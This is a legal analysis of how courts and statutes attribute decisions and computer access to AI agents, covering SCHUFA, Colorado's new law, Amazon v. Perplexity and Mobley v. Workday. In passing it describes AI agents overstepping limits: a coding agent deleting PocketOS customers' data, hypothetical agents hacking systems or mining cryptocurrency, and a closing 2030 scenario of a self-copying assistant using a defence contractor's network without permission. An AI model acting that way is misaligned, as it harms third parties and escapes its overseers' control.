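Unlike the majority in Pintarich, the European judges did not look for anyone's mental process. They also did not have to say that a computer had decided something, because the decision-making was SCHUFA's. The result is convincing for a lender that follows the score nearly every time. It is less clear for one that departs from the score in a quarter of cases, because the court put no number on "strongly". As Verfassungsblog observes, a factual finding turned the score into a decision. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sells it to one bank and only a prediction when it sells it to another, and SCHUFA may not know how closely either bank follows it.

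The CJEU's test also differs from the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, under which an output that a person evaluates is a recommendation. A company could therefore correctly call its score a recommendation in its AI Act paperwork and still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law that regulates a score without calling it a decision. The law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which had regulated "high-risk" systems, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) appeared in May, a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still have delayed the law.

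The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The decision must concern matters such as access, eligibility, selection or pay, or terms that could seriously limit access. The law applies if automated technology "materially influenced" the decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or constraining the choice. If an employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top twenty, both conditions are probably met, even if the manager makes every later choice unaided.

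Adding a human therefore does not take a system outside Colorado's law if the system's output still materially influences the result. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can avoid the restriction if a human really makes the decision, which gives it a reason to put a human in the process, if only for show. Colorado requires the deployer to give notice before it uses the technology and, within thirty days of an adverse decision, to explain in plain language what role the technology played. The consumer can then request "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

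The law requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". An investigator can easily check authority and training. Deference is harder to detect, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 98 per cent of the time may be approving its results without checking them, or the software may usually be right. A better test than the agreement rate would be to give reviewers some files with known errors and count how many they catch.

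The Colorado General Assembly also required courts hearing lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for. Contract terms that shift a party's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other are generally void. Using automated technology is no defence to any existing obligation. These provisions do not refer to the machine's state of mind, and a claimant does not have to prove that the machine, rather than the manager, made the decision. Consumers cannot sue for breaches of the new notice and review duties, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a different way to hold a software vendor liable, which is to treat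 it as the employer's agent.

### An agent that makes thousands of small choices

All these rules are easiest to apply to a single output, such as a letter, a score or a ranking. An AI agent on a long task may not produce one for each person it affects. Suppose an employer gives an agent three weeks to find candidates for an engineering job. The agent chooses search terms, opens some profiles and skips others, writes to people in an order it chooses, and stops pursuing those who reply slowly. It never scores or rejects anybody. At the end it gives eight names to a manager, who hires one of them. No single choice by the agent explains why thousands of other engineers are not on the list.

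Under the Pintarich majority's test, the agent made no decision, because no person reached a conclusion about the engineers it left out. If the employer were an Australian government department, there would be a second obstacle to review. The trial judge in Pintarich cited the principle that a conclusion reached "as a step along the way" to a final decision is ordinarily not reviewable, and nearly everything the agent did was such a step.

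Article 22 is also difficult to apply to the individual steps. A choice of search term is not about anyone in particular, and the manager never saw it, so could not have drawn strongly on it. Colorado's wording fits better because it covers an "action" as well as a decision. The law excludes routine processes such as scheduling and workflow management, but only if they do not materially influence matters such as selection. A defendant could still argue that each of the agent's choices, taken alone, was trivial.

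The best reply is to treat the whole run as one output and judge it by its outcome. A credit score is also the product of many small calculations, and the CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with low scores, without asking which calculation was decisive. Here the manager chose only from the agent's list, so the run determined who could get the job. The run had more influence than SCHUFA's score, because a bank could have ignored a low score, but the manager did not know that the other engineers existed. Colorado's test supports the same approach, since a shortlist of eight constrains the choice and affects its outcome.

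This reply works well for an engineer whose profile the agent opened and set aside, because the agent processed that person's data and leaving them off the list looks like an action about them. It works less well for someone whose profile was on a page the agent never reached. That person lost the same chance, but a court might say there was no decision "about" them because the agent did nothing with their data. They may not know they have a complaint, and a log of the profiles the agent opened would not contain their name. An employer could reduce this problem by recording the agent's search terms and stopping rules and testing whether they systematically miss certain groups.

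The reply also helps to identify the defendant. The employer, which deployed the agent, would have Colorado's notice and review duties. The agent's developer would share liability for discrimination only if it had marketed, configured or otherwise provided the agent for this kind of use. The manager could not fix the problem by carefully reviewing the eight finalists, because the people with a grievance are not among them. A meaningful review would have to start from the profile of the engineer who complained.

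Treating an agent's run as a whole does not help when the harm does not come from a choice about a person. The agent at PocketOS deleted car rental firms' data, but it was not deciding whether any customer could have a loan, a job or a car. Even if a court combined all the agent's steps, it would not find a consequential decision under Colorado's law or an automated decision about an individual under Article 22. A rental firm that lost its bookings would have to sue in contract or negligence, neither of which would require it to prove that anyone had made a decision.

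## Who acts when an AI agent uses a computer

Under American hacking law, a website owner who wants to keep AI agents out has to prove that a particular person entered its computers without permission, but not that anyone made a decision. Amazon tried to prove this after the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser whose optional built-in agent, the Assistant, could shop on Amazon.com for users. In 2026 a trial judge found that Perplexity was probably the one entering Amazon's computers, but five months later an appeals court held that it was the user.

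Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. Nearly any computer used for interstate business counts as protected. The statute is mainly criminal, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that "accessing" a computer means entering the system or a part of it, such as a folder or a database.

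### From the user's browser to Perplexity's servers

The appeal judges took their technical account from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity. Comet can look like a single agent on Perplexity's servers, but it has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, the Assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. When a user asks for a kettle from Amazon, they work together roughly like this:

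1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the user's screen.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. The AI systems there work out what to do next and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, for instance by clicking a link, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

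Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers do not, though they may receive pictures of any account pages the browser displays. The user's password stays on the user's device, as does the cookie that Amazon uses to recognise a customer who has already logged in.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through a user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon said it could not tell the Assistant from a human customer.

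On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop "using, enabling, or deploying" AI agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). "Using" makes Perplexity the intruder, but "enabling" would fit a company whose customers do the intruding. A lawyer's letter can cover both possibilities, but in court Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself accessed its computers.

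### Two descriptions of the same purchase

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is over. She found "strong evidence" that "Perplexity, through its Comet browser, accesses" customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

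On 4 August 2026, a panel of three appeal judges cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers, with the help of the Assistant".

Both judges used instrumental framing, but they disagreed about whose tool the software was. Judge Chesney treated it as Perplexity's means of access, and Judge Smith treated it as the user's. Neither described the software itself as the intruder.

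### What each company argued

Perplexity argued that only the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Access is defined as entry into the computer system itself, and no Perplexity computer had contacted Amazon's servers. Amazon's data went to the user's computer, which then passed on screenshots. The CFAA also requires intention, and Perplexity argued that any intention was the user's, because the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without anyone thinking that Apple has visited Amazon.

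Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions should be attributed to the company whose servers direct them, so Perplexity accessed the store through the Assistant. A traditional browser passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates them, following instructions from Perplexity's servers at each step. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to an arsonist who says, "I didn't send that mail bomb, the postman did". Perplexity replied that its users were not deliverymen, since they activated and directed the Assistant.

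Perplexity's claim about intention is too strong. Someone who asks for a kettle intends to get a kettle, but may have no view about which links the Assistant should click. Those choices come from Perplexity's model. But that doesn't mean Perplexity intended them, because possibly none of its employees knew about the kettle. Amazon describes the Assistant as both autonomous and directed by Perplexity, which is consistent only if "autonomous" means independent of the user. The postman comparison is also weak, because a postman doesn't order the parcel he delivers.

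The judges seemed unsure at the hearing on 11 June. Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that the panel also resisted Perplexity's comparison with ordinary browsers. The panel did not answer Judge Hinderaker's question in its opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote afterwards that AI intent was irrelevant, because the panel had treated the Assistant as a tool that users operate.

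### Two earlier cases about Facebook

Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion it caused messages to go to its users' friends within Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable under the CFAA. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reports that Judge Chesney cited this case to support two points: that a customer's permission does not count as authorisation from Amazon, and that a platform can revoke authorisation by letter.

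The appeal panel replied that the judges in Power Ventures had mostly analysed authorisation and had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers. The panel did not treat that assumption as settling whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, which was the question in dispute.

Perplexity preferred a comparison to *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension called UpVoice. UpVoice recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users during normal browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. The trial judge declined to extend the CFAA to this, partly because the extension wasn't "proactively" accessing Facebook's servers. Judge Smith thought this comparison was also imperfect, because the Assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection". The Assistant causes new requests to Amazon, as Power Ventures caused messages within Facebook,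 but Perplexity receives the resulting pages from the user's computer, as BrandTotal received its data.

### Why the user and not Perplexity

The panel then turned to the word "whoever", which means a person or a company. Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant, no matter how sophisticated, is "a tool, not a person" under the statute. This rules out the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but Amazon had never sued the Assistant. Perplexity and the user are both persons, and either could use a tool. Judge Smith therefore went on to consider whether Perplexity "uses a tool (the Assistant)" to access Amazon's computers.

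The panel answered no because of how the data flowed. In its view, Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but these activities did not "by themselves" amount to entry. This reasoning is persuasive up to a point, but direct contact between two computers cannot be the whole test. Suppose a criminal installs malicious software on a stranger's laptop and uses it to get into the stranger's bank account. Only the laptop contacts the bank, while the criminal's own computer receives information and sends instructions. The criminal, rather than the laptop's owner, would still be the one who broke into the account.

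The criminal controls that software without the owner's knowledge, whereas a Comet user switches the Assistant on and gives it a task. Control therefore seems to matter more than the route the data takes, although the route is evidence of who has control. The panel left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry", and did not explain how much control that would take. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman describes an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which a software provider becomes the one who acts. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

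The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even though Amazon's case was civil, because the CFAA's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The panel thought Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, would stretch a law against hacking too far. That reading might also expose Comet's users to prosecution as conspirators or accomplices for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers, and the panel doubted that Congress had wanted that.

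The rule of lenity is a good reason not to punish Perplexity under an unclear statute, but it doesn't show that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed the computer. In a negligence or contract claim, the rule normally wouldn't help Perplexity, and a judge would have to decide who was responsible without it.

Amazon's reading might make users accomplices, but the panel's reading makes them the people who access Amazon's computers, which is the first thing a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. Their protection then depends on the second element, authorisation. That protection is probably strong, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* treated authorisation as a gate that is either open or closed, and a customer with a working password is through the gate. But the panel did not decide the point, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

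The ruling is less convincing on Amazon's second claim, under California's computer crime statute. That law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. A user who asks for a kettle causes the Assistant to visit Amazon, and the company whose servers send the instructions for each click arguably does too. The panel acknowledged that the state definition might be broader, but wrote that the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access. It then reached the same conclusion as before, without explaining why only the user was a cause.

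### The limits of the ruling

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agentic AI. Judge Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel interpreted one word, "access", for one product on the evidence then before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, for the Assistant's actions. It also did not finally decide the CFAA claim, because a court considering a preliminary injunction asks only whether the claimant is likely to win. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. For example, Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer.

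A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) mentions other possible claims against AI companies, including breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's movable property). The law firm gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that collecting public data was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. LinkedIn still obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after the trial court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. To make the same claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself, and not only Comet's users, had agreed to its terms.

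On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. It argued that the panel had failed to respect Judge Chesney's findings of fact, and warned of "rogue actions" by AI agents inside secure systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. It complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, and said the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

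The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, so the panel's ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the lawsuit continues. By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint, in which it accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the panel relied heavily on the existing record, new evidence about the servers could reopen the question of who accesses the store.

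### If the agent worked differently

If Perplexity ran both the browser and the AI on its own servers, and the user only typed a request into a phone, Perplexity's computers would log in to Amazon with the customer's credentials and fetch the pages. The panel's main reason for treating the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers would no longer apply, and Judge Tung's image of a user handing over a key would fit well. If a court found that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, it would then consider whether the access was authorised. Power Ventures would be a serious problem for Perplexity at that stage, because Amazon had told the company to stay out.

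A court could still decide that the user is the one who acts. Goldman compares the question to *Cablevision*, a copyright case in which the court held that customers of a video recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button. But a user who asks an agent to buy a kettle leaves most choices to the software, unlike a customer who picks a programme to record. In another of Goldman's examples, *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a company supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as he understands the unclear facts, relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Neither case settles who "accesses" a computer under the CFAA.

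The location of the browser may decide whether the developer has a case to answer under the CFAA, a criminal statute, even though it makes no difference to the customer, who gets the same kettle, and perhaps little to Amazon. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that their designs are less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA if the user's device contacts other people's systems. Developers can follow that advice without giving users any more control over what the agent does.

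Amazon told the court that an agent running on the user's computer, as Comet does, can already pick the website itself. Its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, described a user who says "order paper towels" without naming a shop. In that example, Perplexity's system sends the Assistant to Amazon, where the Assistant presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through secured pages. Amazon concluded that "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store" and that Perplexity "made all the decisions". The refusal to rehear the case is not a ruling on this argument.

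The data still travels by the same route, so the panel's reasoning favours treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon. But the opinion describes a user who gets help with "specific acts on Amazon.com", and the CFAA requires intentional access. One answer is that the user intended the agent to buy from any suitable shop, including Amazon. That is reasonable when the user has an Amazon account and has logged in to it through Comet, but much less reasonable if the agent enters a system the user has never heard of.

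Amazon's conclusion also needs further support. Software on Perplexity's servers selected the store, and Amazon would need a reason to treat that selection as the company's own intention. Evidence about how Perplexity built the system could provide that reason. If its engineers had instructed the software to try Amazon first, people at Perplexity would have chosen the store. The case against the user would be stronger if the software picked Amazon only because the user's past orders came from there.

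A website may withdraw permission for an agent while the agent is running and the user is away. Suppose a customer asks Comet to watch the price of a camera for three weeks and buy it if the price falls, then goes on holiday with the computer running. On the fifth day, Amazon writes to the customer and Perplexity to withdraw permission for the agent, but the customer does not read the message. The customer's browser still makes every request, so the opinion implies that the customer is still accessing Amazon. A standing instruction can reasonably count as the user's until the user withdraws it, as with a regular payment from a bank account.

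But the panel described an Assistant that relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. After the first day the user gives no further direction, while the servers keep sending instructions. From the fifth day Perplexity also knows that Amazon objects, and it could stop the task if it can identify it. A claimant could argue that continuing to run the task is the kind of control that the panel left for a later case. Perplexity might answer that it is only keeping a service running, as an email provider does when it sends a message that a customer scheduled earlier. That answer is stronger for repeated price checks than for an agent that finds the camera sold out and starts visiting sites nobody mentioned.

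Many long tasks would combine all three changes, because an agent that must keep working while the user's laptop is shut has to run on another machine. The developer's servers would then make the requests, the software would choose the sites, and the user's only link to each visit would be the original instruction. If such an agent enters a system that neither the user nor anyone at the developer had in mind, as AI agents under test did in 2026, there may be a "whoever" who ran the software but no person who intended the access.

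## Agent, tool or person

The judges in the Perplexity appeal called the shopping software "a tool, not a person" and treated the shopper as its user. Many people would call the same software an agent, which in law is different from a tool. A legal agent acts for someone else, who may be liable for what the agent does.

Engineers use "agent" to describe what a piece of software can do, while lawyers use it to describe a relationship between two persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a standard textbook that describes AI agents as programs that operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change and pursue goals. A program could do all of this on an isolated computer without acting on anyone's behalf. A neighbour who agrees to sign for somebody's parcel is probably that person's legal agent for that errand, even though it requires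 little autonomy.

### The elements of legal agency

American courts often take their definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides the definition in section 1.01 into four elements:

1. The principal shows that it agrees to the arrangement.
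2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent shows agreement too, or performs the service that the principal asked for.

The coding agent at PocketOS comes close to meeting all four requirements. The company gave it a task, the work was for the company's benefit, and someone there could have stopped it or changed its instructions. Gabison and Xian doubt that AI agents can consent, but this matters less if performing the service is enough to show consent, as Chang's summary suggests.

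The larger obstacle to treating software as an agent is that it has no legal personality, while the Restatement's comments, which Chang quotes, discuss when "a person may be an agent". The "electronic agents" in some American contract statutes are a separately defined category. Under section 1.02, what the parties call their relationship does not settle whether it is agency, so a vendor does not give its customers legal agents by advertising "AI employees".

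### What principals would gain and lose

If a legislature decided that AI agents could be legal agents, the consequences for a deployer would depend on whether the AI resembled an employee. The Restatement treats an agent as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of that work, even if the employer was careful. Gabison and Xian point out that hiring a contractor does not trigger this liability. Courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at both the contract and the degree of control. A company that writes detailed instructions for a coding agent and can halt it at any time looks like an employer. Someone who asks a consumer app to book a holiday has much less control over how the app works, and looks more like a contractor's customer.

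A car rental firm that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion would benefit if the law treated the coding agent as an employee. In a negligence claim today, the firm has to prove that PocketOS was careless. It would then have to prove only that the agent committed a wrong in the course of its assigned work. That could also be difficult, because a court would need a standard of reasonable care for software. It would have to decide, for instance, whether a reasonable coding agent checks what a key gives access to before using it.

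If courts treated an AI system as an agent, its deployer would gain a defence. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the rule that an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A California hospital avoided vicarious liability for a sexual assault by an employee because the assault fell outside the employee's job. If a coding agent started mining cryptocurrency on a company's servers and crashed its customers' systems, the company could similarly argue that the agent was pursuing a project of its own. The court would then have to decide whose purposes the software meant to serve. If the court treated the software as a tool, it would not face that question, and the customers would need to show that the company was careless in what it allowed the software to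 do.

Human agents are also personally liable for the wrongs they commit, but an AI agent with no money would not be a useful second defendant. Treating AI systems as legal agents would therefore help claimants most when a careful deployer's AI did its assigned work badly, and help deployers most when the AI did something unrelated to its task.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. The federal laws against job discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Under agency law, a principal is usually liable for what its agent does. Mobley argued that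 these statutes also make the agent itself liable, as if it were the employer.

Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and that Workday is just a software vendor. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim go ahead. She held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. At this early stage she had to take Mobley's factual allegations as true. He alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than apply criteria that employers had set. Workday promised on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". One rejection arrived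 at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied.

Judge Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats delegating work to "an automated agent" differently from delegating it to a human. She discussed an earlier case, *Spirt*, in which an outside administrator allegedly calculated retirement benefits from tables that gave men more. Under Workday's argument, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations. At the hearing, she had asked Workday about a vendor that knowingly supplies a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this do not intend to discriminate, so unless the vendor counts as their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

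In this reasoning the legal agent is Workday, not its software, but Judge Lin reached that result by describing the software as something that acts. Workday qualifies, she wrote, "because its tools are alleged to perform a traditional hiring function". She contrasted those tools with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in determining whom to hire. Plaintiffs can therefore support a claim that a vendor is an agent by citing its advertisements that its software makes hiring decisions.

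Two of Mobley's other theories failed. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, but did not adequately allege that it found workers for employers. He also alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and awareness of a discriminatory effect is not enough. The surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent, so Mobley does not have to prove anything about the mental state of Workday or its software.

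### The problem of control

Judge Lin relied on earlier cases about delegated functions and did not work through the Restatement's four elements. Chang argues that the Restatement is nevertheless the ruling's real basis. The discrimination statutes do not define "agent", and the US Supreme Court held in *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992) that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning. If a higher court agrees with Chang, Mobley will have to show that employers control Workday. That is awkward because Judge Lin distinguished an earlier case partly because nobody had alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday and its tools.

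Chang calls this solution "Functional Control Inversion". An employer cannot inspect the rules the software uses to rank people, but it keeps the right to reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. According to the Restatement's comments, a principal who fails to use a right of control still has it, and an agent can exercise professional judgement that the principal has no right to direct.

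The right to end the contract proves very little, because every customer has it. The right to override individual rejections is better evidence. Yet Chang thinks delegation is clearest where recruiters never see the people the software has rejected, and recruiters can hardly override a rejection they don't know about. The theory works only if employers could step in but almost never do. Many employers may well fit that description, but somebody has to prove it for each one.

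The same difficulty affects products that rank candidates for a recruiter to review. Under Chang's theory, the vendor is an agent if recruiters in practice approve whatever the software recommends, but not if they treat its ranking as one input among several. This is close to the European test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, and has the same drawback of making the vendor's legal position depend on how its customers behave. A developer that only publishes a model, which an employer then runs itself, falls outside the theory because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer.

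Rejections within minutes show that no human read the file. Chang also takes them as confirmation that the software acts autonomously, but an employer might have told the system to reject anyone without a nursing licence, and a system that applies such a rule is doing what a spreadsheet does. A fast rejection was enough to get Mobley past a motion to dismiss, but at trial he will need evidence of who set the criteria.

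### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged forty or over. Mobley had met the "low bar" for provisional approval, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described it. Chang reports that Workday had disclosed processing about 1.1 billion applications. In January 2026 Workday argued again that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, a reading that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive.

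In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law continue. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that Workday argued it should be liable only where the employer would be too. The court disagreed, because in California an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The state's regulators had adopted a similar rule in October 2025. They define an agent as "any person acting on behalf of an employer, directly or indirectly", including one who does so through an automated decision system. The definition is carefully drafted to recognise that software may do the work while still making a person the agent. The agreement between Judge Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang takes it to be, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's earlier ruling and the lawyers had every reason to write their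 latest complaint to fit it.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which differs from the description on its old website. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If this is right, many plaintiffs can't use the agency theory, because their employers delegated nothing to the AI. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

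Workday also argues that a court can judge agency only job by job. Judge Lin's test gives this argument some support. Workday says its customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features, according to a later order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Workday could therefore be the agent of an employer that lets the software reject people, but only a supplier to one that ignores it.

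### Developers as "shadow principals"

Mobley's theory works because Workday screened applicants for employers who were its customers. It is harder to assign a role to the developer of a personal AI agent, who sells the software to a user and then keeps influencing what it does. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer instructs it to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The user never sees those instructions. If the user is the principal and the software takes the place of the agent, the developer has no role in the relationship, even though it wrote the instructions.

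The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". She argues that they fit no existing category of agency law, which leaves courts without a clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. She proposes adapting fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty an agent owes a principal, to account for the developer's influence. In the shopping example, the developer would then be liable to the user for steering purchases towards its partners.

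This puts the duty on the party that can comply with it, and avoids the fiction that a program can be loyal. A rule against undisclosed commercial steering could do much the same without any agency law, though it would cover fewer kinds of influence. A duty of loyalty to the user also does little to protect third parties. For example, an agent that breaks into a stranger's system to find its user a cheaper flight harms the stranger while serving the user. Lee wants to protect third parties as well, which would require the developer or deployer to owe them a duty directly.

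### Legal duties without personhood

To address excessive loyalty, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI and several co-authors propose that developers build "Law-Following AIs" for high-stakes settings, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. These agents would refuse to break the law even when doing so would advance their principal's goals. The law would also impose duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily making them persons. Because current systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, O'Keefe and his co-authors think future agents could identify the applicable rules without developers translating every statute into code, and could ask for help in difficult cases.

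An agent without legal personality cannot pay damages, so a duty on the agent does not by itself determine who pays. Such a duty would let a judge find that the agent's conduct broke a rule, but the victim could collect damages only if a second rule made the deployer or developer liable for the breach.

American legislators have described dangerous AI conduct by comparing it with human crimes, without making the AI a defendant. Kolt notes that safety statutes in California and New York refer to AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if ... committed by a human". California puts the duty on the company that develops the AI, which must publish how it assesses and reduces such risks.

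Other scholars consider even this unnecessary. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that most harm from AI agents fits existing tort law, with adjustments such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. He seems right about the PocketOS deletion, because the victims can name several companies and describe what each could have done differently. The case for a new legal approach is stronger when nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm.

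### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues imagine that one morning in 2030, somebody lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show that an unclaimed copy of the assistant approved the routing, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

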